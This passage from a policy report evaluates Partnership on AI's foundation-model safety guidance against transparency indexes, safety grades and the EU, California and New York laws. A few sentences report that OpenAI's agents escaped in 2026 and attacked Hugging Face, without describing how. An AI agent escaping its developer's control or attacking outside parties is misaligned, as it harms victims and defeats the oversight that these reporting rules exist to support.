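Most companies leave important items off their ingredient lists. Besides the gaps in the table, six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. These omissions don't clearly breach PAI's minimum, which doesn't require any particular ingredient.

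The companies' reasons for secrecy fit the guidance less well. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages. On computing power, Google cited both trade secrets and the risk that bad actors could piece together its methods. PAI's exception for Frontier models covers harmful details but not trade secrets.

The problem continued into 2026, when *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) called on leading companies to publish the computing power used for each of their models. It quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". Developers that publish their weights are often secretive about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe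 that a widely used definition of open-source AI requires. PAI's guidance is less strict, suggesting only that developers describe their approach to training data.

External evaluation looks better, at least at the leading American companies. Five companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Google wasn't one of them, but it disclosed that it may give a model to trusted outside testers before a wider release, so the count probably understates how common outside testing is. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results along with the models.

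The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, and ranked OpenAI first partly because it works with a range of outside testers. Meta got a D+, xAI a D-, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai got Fs. External testing before release is only one of the six indicators used for these grades, so a company could do well on it and still get a poor grade. In 2026 the institute also began asking companies about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator. The answers matter because PAI's guideline calls for independent third parties. Neither index shows how much time or access the testers generally had.

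It is harder to tell how well companies report incidents. The transparency index has separate indicators for security incidents and misuse, but its published averages combine them with five others, such as rewards for finding flaws and channels for user feedback. The average was 43%. IBM got full marks on all seven indicators, so it must have disclosed adequate information about both kinds of incident. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got no marks.

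According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. We can infer little about developers' own reporting from the increase, because other people can submit incidents to the database and more people use AI every year. OpenAI's public accounts of its agents' escapes in July and September 2026 are closer to the reporting PAI has in mind, though OpenAI could hardly have kept the July attack secret, since it had a victim outside the company.

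Companies do worst on environmental disclosure. Ten of the 13 published none of the key information about the impact of training their models. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions based on where it used the electricity, or zero tons after counting its matching purchases of clean energy. This difference partly supports Google's explanation that the industry has no standard method for reporting these impacts, but a company can publish both figures and explain them, as Meta did. Some companies instead publish the impact of an average request to their model, which is of limited use without the number of requests. Most of them keep that number private.

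PAI's guideline on data workers is about what companies pay, so a company can comply without publishing anything. In 2023 the first edition of the transparency index found all ten companies opaque about data labour. The 2025 edition has twelve indicators on how companies acquire data, one of which covers workers' pay, location and legal protections. IBM scored on all twelve, OpenAI on one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI on none. IBM's point on the worker indicator shows only that it described its practices, since the researchers don't judge whether the pay is enough to live on. There is therefore no good public estimate of how many developers meet this guideline.

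### The trend since 2023

The first transparency index came out in October 2023, the same month as PAI's guidance. The average score was 37 that year, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

Much of this rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2024 companies could submit their own reports for the first time, and they used them to release previously unpublished information. For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, made some of the others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did worse than average. So the rise in 2024 is poor evidence that the guidance worked, and the fall in 2025 doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

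OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data, its energy use and its carbon emissions. These disclosures were about different models, but both companies had once been willing to give the information. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, only Meta and OpenAI, which both had staff in PAI's working group, scored lower in 2025 than in 2023.

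The Future of Life Institute's overall safety grades for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while Meta's rose and three other companies' stayed the same. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level. PAI never asked for such promises, but the change shows that leading companies are moving toward weaker safety commitments.

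### PAI's own promises

Partnership on AI made four promises of its own when it released the guidance. In July 2026 its website still listed all four as future work, even though PAI had made progress on some.

| What PAI said it would do | What it had published under this heading by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring together a group to apply the guidance, with yearly case examples or analysis from a public reporting process | No case examples |
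| Offer practical options for carrying out the main guidelines | A workshop with MLCommons and three checklists, in November 2024 |
| Explore how to share responsibility across the value chain | The July 2024 report on open models |
| Keep the model and release types up to date | A looser definition of Frontier in one checklist, but no change to the web form |

PAI kept its promise on shared responsibility and made a fair start on practical help. The case examples are the most serious omission. If a few companies had described each year which guidelines they followed and where they had trouble, their accounts would have provided direct evidence of adoption and shown PAI which guidelines were too vague to use.

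Partnership on AI (PAI) collects its work on the guidance on a web page called *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The page lists six publications, none later than November 2024, and none of their titles mentions AI agents. PAI has a separate section for its other work on AI safety, but a provider that starts from the guidance will find little about agents beyond the form's question on executing commands.

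### What voluntary guidance can achieve

Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a member of the working group, hoped that the guidance would speed up the development of best practices and "set a normative baseline". Partnership on AI wanted it to help people in different sectors "coordinate expectations and move toward greater accountability". The guidance's supporters never claimed that it would control companies by itself. It could meet these modest aims without a single signatory if customers, journalists or regulators used it to judge what companies do.

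Public scrutiny can change behaviour without penalties. In the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each after researchers asked them for it. Model security is another example. An earlier study of the White House commitments found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to new disclosures companies made for the index.

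These gains came from people who asked specific questions and published the answers for each company by name, and PAI did neither. Companies have not promised to follow its guidance, and if one ignores it, probably no one will notice.

Scrutiny also has limits, because companies can stop cooperating. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues report that 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The five largest developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. A public ranking may therefore push the lowest-scoring companies to improve while putting less pressure on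 those in the middle.

IBM's score of 95 is evidence that a commercial developer can disclose almost everything. But IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so it had less to lose from disclosure than developers of more expensive models. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. A voluntary norm is likely to be weakest for these models, because their developers benefit most from secrecy.

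Signatures would have helped PAI somewhat. Researchers could check companies against the White House commitments because each company had signed them. But companies had also put their names to promises to pause, and they weakened those promises when keeping them became inconvenient. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

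PAI could still carry out the reporting process it promised in 2023. It could ask each of the seven companies that had staff in the working group to publish which of the minimum practices it follows for one current model, and why it skips the rest. Some would probably refuse, as Apple and Microsoft did with the transparency index, but PAI could publish the refusals too.

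## Have governments taken a similar approach?

The European Union and California now legally require developers to do some of what PAI only recommends, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like PAI's guidance, these laws place more demands on developers of more capable models, but they estimate capability mainly from the computing power used in training. How a developer releases a model matters much less under these laws than in the guidance. Two official texts from October 2023 came closer to PAI's method, though neither was binding.

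### British and American advice in 2023

The UK government published its account of emerging safety practices three days after PAI released its guidance. It was writing for "a very small number" of companies with the most advanced models, and it left them to choose among the practices. It considered capability the main source of risk, but it also wanted companies to match their precautions to the stage a model had reached. It listed five stages:

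1. Further training
2. Small-scale use, such as by the company's own staff
3. Large-scale release, such as through an API
4. The addition of tools or internet access
5. Irreversible release, such as publishing the weights

This list handles internal use better than PAI's form does. Training and staff use are separate stages, so a company might have to improve its security before its own employees could use a model. Giving a model tools is also a separate stage.

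The British government also suggested information that companies could give the authorities before training a model, including the computing power and data they planned to use, evidence from smaller models, the dangerous abilities they expected, and why the training run was safe enough. This covers much of PAI's pre-systems card and its safety case for development, and the government would see it even if no law required companies to share it.

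In the same month, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, looked at models that the White House commitments had left out. Its *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023) sorts systems much as PAI does, by whether they are at the frontier and whether their developers limit access to them.

For systems behind the frontier, NAIAC's advice depended on whether a company controls access to the system or anyone can download and alter it. A company that controls access may understand the risks but usually keeps its findings private. NAIAC wanted the government to encourage such companies to extend their voluntary commitments to these systems, particularly on independent testing and sharing information about risks. When anyone can download and alter a system, there is no single version to test, and the companies with the most testing experience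 may face legal and technical obstacles to working on the system. NAIAC therefore wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop test methods with universities, civil society and industry.

PAI's guidance gives providers different tasks depending on how they release a model. NAIAC would also vary who does the testing, so that someone still examines altered versions of an open model after its provider has turned to other work. The committee admitted that no clear line separates frontier models from others, and PAI's guidance has the same problem.

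### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which are essentially foundation models. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, every provider of such a model has four duties:

- Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it
- Give documentation to companies that build on the model
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
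- Publish a summary of the training data

Providers of open models are exempt from the first two if they use a free and open licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This reverses PAI's stated principle that more available models need more extensive guidance. The exemption makes some sense because these providers have already disclosed part of what the documentation would contain, but the weights don't show which tests the provider ran or what it found.

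The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". According to *Article 51*, in the edition published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, these are models with "high impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. The provider of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

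The EU's class resembles PAI's Frontier class because both compare a model with the best of its time. The Commission has to update its thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". A dangerous model could therefore leave the EU's class as other models improve. However, the Commission has to adopt a legal act to raise the compute threshold, so a competitor's new release doesn't raise it automatically.

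DATUREX's *Art. 55 AI Act* lists the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, which is similar to red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from attack.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. The code is optional, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. By contrast, companies that don't follow PAI's guidance don't have to explain anything.

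According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers models that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Other internal uses are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), so at least on paper, a company can't avoid the strictest duties by using its best model only internally.

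Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

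Incidents in 2026 have tested this system. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to develop ways of checking what providers report. Its signatories argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. PAI's form has the same weakness, but the Commission, unlike PAI, can investigate.

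### California and New York

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The table compares the two laws with the EU's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
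| Strictest duties apply to | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | The same as in California |
| Open weights | Partial exemption, except for models with systemic risk | No separate rules | No separate rules |
| Internal use | Covered if the model has systemic risk, and in some other cases | The company's published framework must cover it; the state receives summaries of risk assessments | Included in the definition of catastrophic risk |
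| Reporting of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines differ greatly in size. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties under the California law. Developers must publish a frontier safety framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Only the large developers in the table must publish the framework and send the risk assessments.

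California gives internal use more attention than PAI does. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that a company's framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights and governs its own use of frontier models. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. None of PAI's Closed cells includes a comparable duty to report regularly outside the company.

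According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers made these summaries confidential and removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers publish their other disclosures in California, whereas the comparable EU documents go directly to regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that a company can comply by including the required information in the system cards it already publishes.

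California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, which can make voluntary promises enforceable. But each company still decides what to promise. Like PAI's guidance, the law sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so companies with vaguer frameworks will find it easier to comply.

New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from one of a few causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that incident reports are exempt from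 the state's public records law.

A company must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but as far as anyone knows, nobody was injured. Neither category would cover the attack, so it would have to be reported only if another part of the definition applies, which it might. PAI's guideline on safety incidents is much broader.

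New York began registering large developers in November 2026, and its attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed its own law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

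### Why lawmakers count computing power

A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that such a model has systemic risk, but the model would need almost three times as many operations to count as a frontier model in California or New York.

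The company can make this calculation before training starts, when nobody can test the model. Two people with the same figures will also get the same answer, unlike two people trying to classify Kimi K3 on PAI's form. This matters more for a law than for voluntary guidance, because a company should be able to tell whether it risks a fine. The British government had wanted risk thresholds precise enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had reached them. But it doubted that anyone could yet define tests that would reliably detect every danger, which is harder than measuring computing power.

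The number of training operations is also only a rough guide to danger, which is why PAI declined to rely on size alone. Better training methods let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The EU can designate such a model even if it falls below the threshold, and the Commission acknowledges that wide reach or additional software can make a smaller model risky. The definition in California and New York has no such exception, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations isn't a frontier model there, regardless of its capabilities.

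President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second threshold was a thousand times lower, so it could cover small biology models, as PAI's Advanced type does. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but federal testing continues through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

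### PAI's advice to policymakers

PAI has itself compared its guidance with official rules. In the PAI report *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, Howell and Ifayemi (2024) examined what eight policy frameworks required developers to document, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order, the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct. Only the AI Act and the executive order had binding provisions for model providers. The requirements didn't conflict seriously, mainly because most of them had so little detail.

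Howell and Ifayemi recommended that governments make it an early priority to agree on capability thresholds for regulation. They also found that most official definitions of a powerful model referred to the state of the art without specifying whether that standard would change over time. Their table includes PAI's own guidance for comparison and lists no threshold for it. PAI was therefore asking governments for something it hadn't managed to provide itself, but the advice was still good because a regulator has to know which companies to regulate.

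In November 2024, while independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, Partnership on AI made three recommendations to the EU and other policymakers:

| PAI's recommendation | What the EU does |
|---|---|
| Write guidance that can change | The Commission can amend the Act's thresholds and its lists of required documentation |
| Tailor it to the type of model and release | The Act has two classes of model and a partial exemption for open ones, but no separate rules for access through an API or for research releases |
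| Cover more organisations than model providers | Companies that build AI systems have duties elsewhere in the Act; people who modify a model become its providers only in exceptional cases |

The EU matches the first recommendation best, but it didn't need PAI's advice to do so. The Act was already law by November 2024, so PAI could no longer influence its basic structure, though it could still influence the code. The experts had published their first draft of the code earlier that month.

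### Influence or resemblance?

None of this shows that PAI's guidance influenced the laws. The guidance's clearest official recognition is still its entry in the OECD's catalogue. PAI's *Public Policy* page says the organisation helps to "shape AI policy" and names NIST, the OECD and the UN among the bodies it works with. This shows that PAI has access to policymakers, but not that they used its guidance.

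The similarities have simpler explanations than PAI's influence. NAIAC's recommendations don't mention PAI, although they come closest to its two-way classification. The British government published its text too soon after PAI's for the final guidance to have affected it much, though officials may have seen drafts. By then, people working on AI policy commonly distinguished frontier models from others and open models from closed ones, and many of the same companies were advising both PAI and governments.

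SB 53 does give PAI a possible route to future influence. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A company could name PAI's guidance there and specify which guidelines it follows. It would then have to implement that part of its framework or risk a fine.
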